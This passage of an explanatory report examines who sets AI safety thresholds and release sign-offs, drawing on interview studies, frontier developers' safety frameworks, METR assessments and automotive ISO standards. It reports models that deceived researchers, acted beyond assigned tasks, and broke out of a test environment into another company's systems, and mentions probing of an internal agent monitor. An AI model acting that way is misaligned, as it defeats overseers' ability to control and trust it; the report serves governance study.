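Safety teams probably also borrow references because they are available and easy to defend. The developers of the simulated braking system took their 93% detection rate from a published example, and the Brazilian team took its categories from a government list. Neither team started from what the people affected by errors would accept. Concern for an organisation's credibility could also influence a safety decision, either by delaying a release or by drawing attention to embarrassing faults instead of more dangerous ones.

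Experts who can't define a harmful answer in advance may likewise recognise one when they see it. Relying on this is riskier for safety than for sorting proposals. Reading examples is a good way to discover criteria, but it can easily miss a rare harm, as a small user trial can.

A complete lack of thresholds is less likely to carry over to safety-critical projects. The car engineers interviewed in 2021–22 had targets for the whole vehicle, even if they struggled to derive limits for the machine-learning parts. The Brazilian team was also under unusually little pressure to set a threshold, since the platform, as one interviewee put it, "doesn't need AI to work". A company whose product could injure people has stronger reasons to set a limit, but if the product can't work without the model, the company also has stronger reasons to accept a poor result. One project with no injuries at stake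 can't show which reasons would prevail. Finding out would require reconstructing a real safety decision in a similar way, using dated documents and interviews with the people who made it.

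## Who signs off and what power they have

Even with a written threshold, someone must decide what happens when a product misses it. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot for medicine questions is due to launch on Monday. The company allows one dangerous answer per 1,000 test questions, but the chatbot gives three.

Four people are likely to have a say. The product owner, often called a product manager, is responsible for what the chatbot does and when it launches. A safety or ethics reviewer examines the test results and recommends changes. Legal counsel judges whether the launch would break the law or lead to a lawsuit. An executive settles disagreements and may have set the launch date. A technical leader can also have the final say. At Cohere, a developer of language models, the chief executive has delegated it to the chief scientist, according to a company document quoted in *Evaluating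 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Advising, delaying and blocking

How much the reviewer's objection matters depends on what power the company has given the role.

| Reviewer's power | What happens on Monday | How the product owner can still launch |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The chatbot launches unless the product owner agrees to wait | Disregard the advice |
| Delay | The launch waits until the review is over | Wait, then launch the same chatbot |
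| Block | The launch waits until the chatbot meets the limit | Persuade someone more senior to overrule the reviewer, if the rules allow it |

In practice these powers overlap. A two-week delay can ruin a launch planned for Christmas, and a reviewer whose boss overrules every block is in effect an adviser. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Who Can Say No?*, a theoretical paper on the control of AI companies, that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. They would ask a company to name the person who decides and to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. That figure matters more than the number of launches stopped, because a reviewer who persuades a team early doesn't need to stop the launch.

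### Reviewers without a product

Most of the ethics staff in the interview studies could only advise. Ahlawat and colleagues give the most detailed account, based on 26 interviews at eight companies in 2023. Half of the participants worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly sell to other businesses. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," said one participant, whose team had to find product teams willing to work with it.

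Much therefore depended on personal relationships. One applied researcher, among the first people hired for a new ethics team, relied on "folk knowledge" from colleagues to learn which systems the team should audit. The product teams that cooperated were often those whose members cared about fairness and had time to help, so the products that got the most attention weren't necessarily the riskiest.

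Cooperation didn't guarantee proper access either. An applied scientist couldn't get a test connection that behaved like the version customers would use, and had to write programs to collect the product's answers from outside. The same scientist said the instructions for one major launch were to work for three months, and summed up the rest as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

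Responsibility had been even less clear in late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. One kept running into the question "Whose job is this?" A data scientist who volunteered saw ethical problems but said more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny. By contrast, 21 of the 26 people in the 2023 interviews were full-time employees rather than contractors or volunteers. The researchers recruited participants differently for the two studies, so these figures can't measure how much the field had changed.

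Ethics staff usually said that product managers held the power. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports this from 25 undated interviews, mostly with ethics workers. Product managers decided whether a team had time for a fairness test or money to replace a bad dataset.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 product managers in the United States and a survey of 303 people in similar jobs in several countries. The interviews are undated but took place before the paper first appeared in January 2025. By contrast, these managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who upheld standards set by their leaders, rather than as "gatekeepers" who decided what to release. They could review their own team's work or protect private data without special support, but they needed the organisation's backing to delay a product.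 They may have played down their power to avoid blame for bad launches. But if they were right, a reviewer who persuades a product manager may still need to persuade someone else to stop a release.

### Which arguments changed products

Ethics staff had the most success when they could point to the law. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, this would override "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had whole teams working on legally required documentation or on fairness in the delivery of advertisements. But the researchers didn't recruit legal or policy staff, so this account of lawyers' power comes from their colleagues. Lawyers might remember more occasions when executives accepted the legal risk.

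Another approach was to present an ethical problem as a fault in the product. Ali and colleagues interviewed a PhD student who rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This works best when a fix benefits many users. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that a "little sliver of content" wouldn't help it meet its main goals.

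Reviewers temporarily gained power during crises such as elections or public unrest, when companies worried about their reputations and let ethics staff make changes quickly. Some of this work continued afterward. During such periods, one engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a broader project on the subject.

Reviewers sometimes won part of an argument even without a crisis. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature that it wanted to sell, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. In 2019, volunteers in several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and their results led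 each organisation to set up a full-time team.

### What release procedures achieved

At some companies, ethics review had become mandatory before release, alongside checks on privacy, security and accessibility. It had often been optional at first. One participant in the 2023 interviews remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, until the company's leaders required it.

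Under these procedures, product teams had to submit documents such as risk assessments, fairness measurements and benchmark comparisons, and particular people had to approve each stage. Participants said senior leaders read the documents closely and asked whether a team had reported only its best results. Reviewers could require essential changes before a launch, while the team left changes that took longer for a later release.

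This gave reviewers something close to a power to delay launches, and perhaps to block them when a change was essential. It is unclear how strong that power was, because Ahlawat and colleagues don't report details such as how often reviewers held up a launch or how many of the postponed changes teams eventually made. A team could keep moving a safety fix to the next release and still comply with the procedure.

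A few people interviewed by Ali and colleagues described a more selective system. Product teams completed an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to review and approve any product whose assessment identified a "sensitive use". Interviewees mostly liked this arrangement, but few had it. It also depends on honest assessments, and a team in a hurry has a reason not to report a sensitive use. Someone outside the team could check a random sample of the products that never reached the committee.

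Like red teaming, ethics review often started late. Teams consulted ethics staff after they had trained the model, when collecting new data could mean missing the launch.

Some people wanted a much stronger power. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups proposed that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should have a veto, and that nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. The participants already had an interest in responsible AI, and they were describing what they wanted rather than what their companies did.

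### When a policy changes nothing

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's official policy and what actually happens. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms. In one, people don't follow the policy, and in the other, they follow it but it has little effect on the outcome it was meant to improve.

People can bypass a policy. One director at a large technology company had never consulted its fairness team. He said that each product team had its own standards and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised algorithms from his part of the company for racial bias. He is only one director, but the researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about such teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI or ethics team at their company.

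In one case from the 2023 interviews, people followed a policy, but its results were uncertain. An ethics team added a fairness measure to the software its company used to compare versions of a product. Engineers could then see the fairness result beside the business results, but one participant said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often an update exceeds the limit on such a measure and still gets approved. If the measure flagged 40 of 1,000 updates and the company released 38 of those 40 unchanged, the measure would have had almost no direct effect on releases. It might still have encouraged engineers to fix problems before submitting updates, so the company should also compare fairness results from before and after it introduced the measure.

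A missing threshold makes decoupling more likely. When ethics staff showed engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer, and without a threshold a reviewer can report a score but can't say the product has failed.

Observation supports the interview findings. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on meetings at a technology organisation between April and November 2023. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that practitioners' resistance to using them was a more pressing problem. The study covered a single organisation, but the researchers could watch people at work as well as hear their accounts.

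### Does "minimum viable ethics" fit the evidence?

A minimum viable product is the simplest version that a company can release and improve later. Ahlawat and colleagues coined the term "minimum viable ethics" for a similar approach to responsibility. A company that takes this approach acts on an ethical concern if doing so helps it obey the law, improve the product or avoid a scandal, but seldom otherwise.

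The best evidence comes from a manager who worked on fairness, who said that if a fairness project carried no near-term legal risk and would clearly hurt the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". The researchers cite eight participants for the wider point that concerns outside the usual justifications rarely led to action. Legal work could even displace other work. One participant's team had moved from transparency and explanation to compliance. The participant thought compliance served the company better than it served the people using its products.

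The theory is hard to disprove because "product quality" can cover almost anything. Participants used the term for false statements, toxic answers and worse service for some groups of users, so nearly every successful intervention can count as a quality improvement. A fairer test would be to find proposed changes that would lose the company money or users and had no legal backing, and count how many went ahead.

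The participants also couldn't always see why a product team had accepted or rejected their advice. The researchers cite 12 of the 26 as having little insight into these decisions or regarding ethics as one of many considerations. Several of the most striking details come from the applied scientist with three months before launch, who also described the missing test connection and the dispute over sensitive requests, and estimated that product teams would choose a superficial fix "9 times out of 10" if ethics staff weren't involved.

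The interviews support the narrower claim that, at these companies in 2023, ethics staff found it very hard to win changes that no law required and that would hurt a product's results. To learn how often ethics staff failed, a researcher would need a list of their recommendations, including those they dropped because they expected a refusal.

### The personal cost of objecting

A reviewer without formal authority has to rely on persuasion, which can be risky. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that it was dangerous to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Another interviewee had started his company's work on AI ethics and then left. He expected to have to become the whistleblower if a serious problem came up around a launch, and he saw no protection for whistleblowers. He also thought the people who had to deliver such news were often too junior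 to do it.

Pay and promotion added to the pressure because companies judged employees by launches and business targets, so time spent on an ethical problem could count against them. Many interviewees said that people from marginalised groups faced greater risks, although they were often the most committed to the work. In 2019, some volunteers had also put their careers at risk by investigating models outside their official duties.

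Frequent reorganisations made matters worse by breaking up the relationships reviewers depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Several participants in the 2023 study lost their jobs in layoffs, some before their interviews and some after. The layoffs gave the remaining staff a reason to avoid looking like an obstacle, even if no one was laid off for objecting.

Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could adopt a similar rule, but it would have to protect people whose objections turned out to be wrong, or employees would speak up only when they were certain.

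### The case for letting product teams decide

Some ethics staff thought product teams should have the final word. The applied scientist who had three months before launch was frustrated by the compromises product teams made for speed, but still said "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done". Product managers also had to make the system useful and affordable. Ahlawat and colleagues cite nine participants who saw their main contribution as giving product teams good information.

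This has some merit, because a reviewer who can block a product but has no responsibility for making it useful may be too cautious. The pharmacy's chatbot might give three dangerous answers in 1,000 and still prevent more mistakes than it causes, if customers would otherwise guess their doses. Safety measures can also do harm. One participant pointed out that blocking answers because they mention certain identities can erase those groups from the product. Others argued that a company can't foresee every problem and has to learn from how people use a release.

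A product owner whose promotion depends on a launch isn't well placed to decide alone whether its risks are acceptable, especially when customers bear them. Participants who had worked on generative AI said that some problems that made the news after a launch were already known inside the company. The company may have judged those risks acceptable or run out of time. A sign-off that included an answer to the reviewer's objection would show which.

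### What has changed since 2023

Responsible-AI work has become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The earlier studies mostly describe individual volunteers and improvised methods, while the more recent ones describe specialised jobs, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said that people had begun to treat AI ethics as more important.

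More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. That total covers the whole period, so it can't show whether the problem has eased, but studies from 2024 and 2025 still report it. Participants in recent studies also describe having too few staff and deadlines so short that they could check for bias only superficially.

Leaders' support seems to make responsible practices more common. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, some of these practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed or the organisation had principles for using AI. Companies with committed leaders may also have more money or stricter customers, which could explain part of the difference.

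New laws have given reviewers a stronger argument, as the participants in 2023 had hoped. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners cite both existing and expected rules to win support from their companies. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) compares interviews with industry professionals to the European Union's AI Act. But those professionals still described unclear ownership of AI governance, and many companies dealt with risks only after something had gone wrong.

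*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), which covers work on the same law, follows three actions that came out of a workshop. All three were reportedly implemented within eight weeks. Keeping logs suited the developers' own priorities, and telling users that they were dealing with AI meant documenting an existing practice. Only the technical documentation was an extra burden. The example shows that a legal requirement can lead to quick action, but two of the three actions required little that the developers didn't already want or do.

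Reorganisations, however, may have reduced reviewers' power. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) reports that many companies cut back or renamed their responsible-AI programmes between late 2024 and 2025, though this is the researchers' comment, not a finding of their survey. After such a cut, a company may still have its checklist and oversight board but have lost the people who knew enough to object. Counting boards and job titles therefore won't show whether reviewers have gained power since 2023. To find out, researchers would need to know how many launches reviewers tried to stop or change, and what happened next.

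## What is known about thresholds at frontier AI developers

Most of the ethics staff and product managers in the earlier studies worked on ordinary commercial products. Frontier developers also have to set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon, at which a company requires stronger safeguards or holds back a model. No one appears to have published an interview study with these companies' staff about how their employers choose thresholds or decide on releases. The available evidence comes from company documents, a few outside assessments, press reports and interviews about related questions.

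### The closest interviews

The interview study closest to this topic is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who used to. The interviews were about automating AI research, which 20 of the 25 considered one of the most severe and urgent risks.

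Participants predicted whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use. As reasons to keep them, twelve mentioned the advantage of withholding a powerful model from competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power. Ten mentioned the pressure to earn money as a reason for release. A startup founder said that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which is hard to do while holding back the best product. If the companies keep their strongest models internal, a threshold that applies only at public release will not cover them.

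The researchers also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when a system crosses them. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line was, the more "decoupled" it became from the risk behind it. A former frontier researcher thought that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits.

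The participants gave opinions and predictions, and the published findings don't describe how any employer set a threshold. The closest thing to an inside account is one frontier researcher's remark that leaders knew about these worries and encouraged staff to discuss them. In the paper's summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, but in the results section, half of the 20 who answered clearly did. The two figures may count different things. A single researcher labelled the themes, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants into categories. The reasons participants gave are therefore more useful than the totals.

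*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) also draws on interviews with ten people, five of whom worked on designing or evaluating models at for-profit companies. Its list of interviewees doesn't name their employers, so readers can't tell whether any worked at a frontier developer.

### Why access is difficult

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get 25 interviews about the future of the field, an easier subject to discuss than an employer's unreleased product. In their review of practitioner studies, Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers and describe access to practitioners as a significant constraint. Few people take part in a release decision, so removing an interviewee's name may not hide their identity.

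Even evaluators invited by a company face restrictions on what they can publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Two weeks later, METR published a larger project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. An academic interviewer would probably get less information than METR did.

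### What the published frameworks commit companies to

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to an unrealistic standard.

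The scores measure what companies have written down, and their actual practice could be better or worse. The reviewers also had to use judgement, but they published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

The frameworks were especially weak on risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm the company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", even for pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make the final decision. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

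Some commitments did include numerical thresholds. In the version quoted in the review, xAI's criteria for release were that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on one benchmark. Both criteria are clear enough for an outsider to check, but they are lenient. If a model answered just under 5% of restricted queries, and each rewording of a request had an independent chance of working, somebody who tried 20 versions would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer. The dishonesty criterion would allow the release of a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on the benchmark.

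Under Amazon's framework, senior leaders were to review a report on the safeguards before making a "go/no-go" decision. This procedure did not specify what result would lead them to choose "no-go".

Companies revise these documents often, so both rules may have changed since. The reviewers found cases where a revision had weakened a commitment without a clear justification. The wording on cyberattacks, for example, can differ greatly between companies and between versions. The table uses the versions that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared in July 2026.

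| Company and version | Condition for the cyber threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Ability |
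| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Ability |

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold for later. The company then dropped the category but kept testing for the ability. A model can also reach a threshold based on ability without reaching one based on harm. For example, a model that can automate attacks would immediately reach OpenAI's "High" level, but might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold if few criminals could use it.

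### How the industry describes its thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, has published several accounts of this work. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour as the main areas of agreement. Companies typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence, starting with one based on capabilities that could enable harm. The thresholds help them decide when a model needs more assessment or safeguards, and when to pause or restrict it.

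According to another report by the Frontier Model Forum, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, and then test for them. This resembles the way car engineers start from a collision they want to prevent, except that the developers don't specify a tolerable rate.

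Biology shows why the rate is missing, since the same knowledge can help a vaccine researcher and an attacker. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a Frontier Model Forum report that draws on discussions among member firms and biosafety experts, describes these thresholds as challenging to set and evaluate. The Forum's reports are good evidence of what member companies are willing to say together, but they don't show which companies wanted stricter limits or which arguments safety teams lost to their managers.

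### When the test is a survey of staff

Anthropic's assessments of whether AI could automate the company's research show more clearly how a threshold is applied. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the results were no longer very informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

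In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers can be badly calibrated. The sample size alone is a serious limitation. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and all of them had said the model couldn't do the job, as many as 17% of the staff could still have thought it could, at 95% confidence.

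Anthropic had updated this threshold, along with the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The public version of the report described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, the private version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two but calling it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

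METR spent 11 weeks on its own assessment between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined staff surveys and internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

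So two groups with access to much of the same private evidence disagreed about a threshold, and the choice of method could move the result across it. Writing down "a factor of 2" isn't enough unless the company also specifies which tasks, models and earlier period to compare. METR's interviews with employees are rare evidence from inside a frontier developer, but they covered how much AI was speeding up research, not why Anthropic had chosen that threshold.

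### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. Jain added that safety mattered to OpenAI both while a model was internal and once customers had it.

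Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the Journal's report that the model hadn't followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Ray also says the model went further than asked without checking back, but the wording doesn't make clear whether that came from Jain. These reported details are separate from what OpenAI confirmed, which is that the model fell short and that deception was one reason.

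The decision is good evidence that a safety result can stop a release at a frontier developer, even one with a planned date. It says much less about the threshold. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but a near miss could be one percentage point on a test or a close vote in a meeting. An interview study would still need to ask:

- Who set the bar? A safety team, a senior executive and a board committee would have different reasons for choosing it, and different powers to change it.
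- When did they set it? A limit written before the tests is a real acceptance criterion. If managers decided only after reading the results, the "bar" may be a description of their discomfort.
- What result would have passed? If the answer is a number, the interviewer should ask how the team measured deception and how it chose the number. If it's a judgement, the interviewer should ask for an example of a model that had just passed.
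- Did the same bar apply inside the company? OpenAI could have cancelled the release and still let its own staff use the model.
- What else was going on? A delay is easier to accept if the model is also expensive to run or a better one is nearly ready.

People at OpenAI might disagree about the answers, so the interviewer would need to speak to a tester and a product manager as well as a senior leader. The dated test plan would be better evidence than their memories.

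The case also became public because OpenAI stopped the release. A model that barely passed would not have drawn the same attention, so the public can't compare this result with the ones OpenAI accepted. Disclosure rules may not solve this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that some of them require companies to explain why they went ahead with a deployment. A cancelled release may therefore be less well documented.

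### A common threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose that companies share a minimum threshold and a procedure for measuring it, though any company could choose a stricter threshold. For misuse, they start from expected annual harm, which is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack, then add up the differences.

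Here is an example with invented figures for one type of cyberattack:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| With the model | 15,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $60 million |

The model adds $40 million of expected harm a year. If the common limit were $50 million, the company could offer the model to the public through its online service. The proposal also adjusts for how the company releases the model. Letting anyone download it might double the added harm to $80 million, because users could remove the safeguards, and the model would exceed the limit. Restricting it to vetted customers might cut the added harm to $10 million. The same model can therefore need different safeguards depending on who gets it, which a threshold based only on ability wouldn't account for.

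An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps and a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attacks succeed. A model that raised each chance to 60% would raise the total to nearly 8%. Modest help at every step can more than double the harm, and a company that tested one step at a time might not notice.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate, and nobody can measure before release how many attempts attackers would make with the model's help. If they made 20,000 instead of 15,000, the added harm in the example would be $60 million and the public service would fail too. Anterola and colleagues say they use their own estimates for illustration. Even the current annual cost of cybercrime, which they take from another study, is uncertain, at about $500 billion with a 90% confidence interval from $100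 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too weak to support any number. For AI that automates research, they propose measuring whether a new model breaks the previous trend in AI progress instead of estimating expected harm. The dispute at Anthropic suggests that this would need a very precise definition of the trend.

### Should each company decide for itself?

The best argument for a common minimum is that companies compete. A company that withholds a dangerous model loses sales, and the public gains little if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. The companies accept this point. Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind has written that its approach works for society only if other organisations provide similar protection. Several frameworks already measure a model's risk against what competitors have released,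 so the companies that use them can all lower their standards without breaking their own rules. The same incentive applied on a smaller scale at the Chinese online retailer, whose red teamer said it aimed to be "the second least" compliant.

A common threshold would also let outsiders compare companies. Today, two companies can describe their commitments in similar terms even though one applies a much looser test.

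There are decent reasons to let companies set their own thresholds, at least for now. Their staff know most about what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. A mistake in a common threshold would affect every developer rather than just one. Thresholds also go out of date quickly. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that any fixed limit would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and that banning progress at that point could do harm. A common limit would also need somebody to enforce it.

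These objections apply more strongly to a common limit than to a common way of measuring risk. Companies could agree on which attacks to model, which tests to run and how to report the results, and then each publish its own limit. That wouldn't stop a reckless company, but it would let others see that the company was being reckless. Choosing the number is partly a political decision. One starting point is California's law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition covers a single incident, so it can't be used directly as a limit on expected harm per year.

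### Letting outsiders check

Someone has to check that the company applied the threshold, regardless of who set it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, including access to staff for interviews, internal documents and live systems. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and banking.

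In the first of two trials in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis.

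A new Illinois law goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework. If the framework uses phrases such as "as appropriate", the auditor may have little to test.

Deng and colleagues argue that evaluators whom a company funds or commissions aren't truly independent, because the company chooses the work and controls its terms. Charnock and colleagues would address part of this problem by agreeing on the terms in advance. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, keep editorial control, and disclose whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company could remove sensitive information but not criticism.

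They recommend starting with three subjects: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The choice of thresholds isn't one of them. Evaluators who could already read the test plans and question staff would be in a good position to add it, and could ask OpenAI's employees what GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to score.

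## What formal standards require and how engineers use them

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, but carmakers work with formal standards that experts from across the industry agree on. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for AI in cars. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI. All three are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a company can claim conformance only if it meets every requirement. None of the three specifies how many pedestrians a camera may miss.

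### ISO 26262 and faults

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 begin with a hazard analysis. They work out what could happen if part of the car malfunctioned, and give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the later work must be. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system. Preventing the system from suddenly wrenching the wheel round gets the strictest level, ASIL D, because no driver could control the car if that happened. Ordinary quality management is usually enough for a gentle drift, since most drivers would correct it.

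ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for random hardware faults. For example, the target for a braking computer might be at most one dangerous fault in 100 million hours. Manufacturers can estimate how often electronic parts fail, so engineers can add up the rates for the computer's parts and check whether it meets the target. Software doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. The standard therefore prescribes a process for software, in which engineers specify, review, test and document their work. One engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues complained about this difference between hardware and software requirements.

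A neural network is software, but it fails occasionally, more like hardware. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and judge the distance to within one metre. No current system can do this every time. Under ISO 26262, engineers should fix each error they find, but thorough testers of a neural network will always find another.

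The standard also assumes that the specification is safe. If nobody has specified that the car should slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction, and the hazard analysis won't produce a requirement to prevent it.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers cases such as a camera that works as intended but can't make out a pedestrian in fog. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. Before release, they have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. Nobody can list the unknown ones, so before release the company must also have a way to monitor its cars once they are on the road.

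The company has to define "acceptable" for the whole vehicle. If a driver is supervising, engineers can often test directly whether the vehicle meets that definition. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the lane-keeping system is allowed to fail at most once per 1,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a failure. Ten cars driven eight hours a day would complete that in 38 days.

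This limit can be so generous because the driver corrects most failures. BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, can't rely on the driver to do so. For such systems, ISO 21448 suggests dividing the vehicle's limit among its components. Werling and colleagues, who describe the method behind the BMW system, found the standard vague on how to divide it. They have their own method to promote, but the engineers interviewed in Sweden in 2021–22, who did not, described the same difficulty.

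### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

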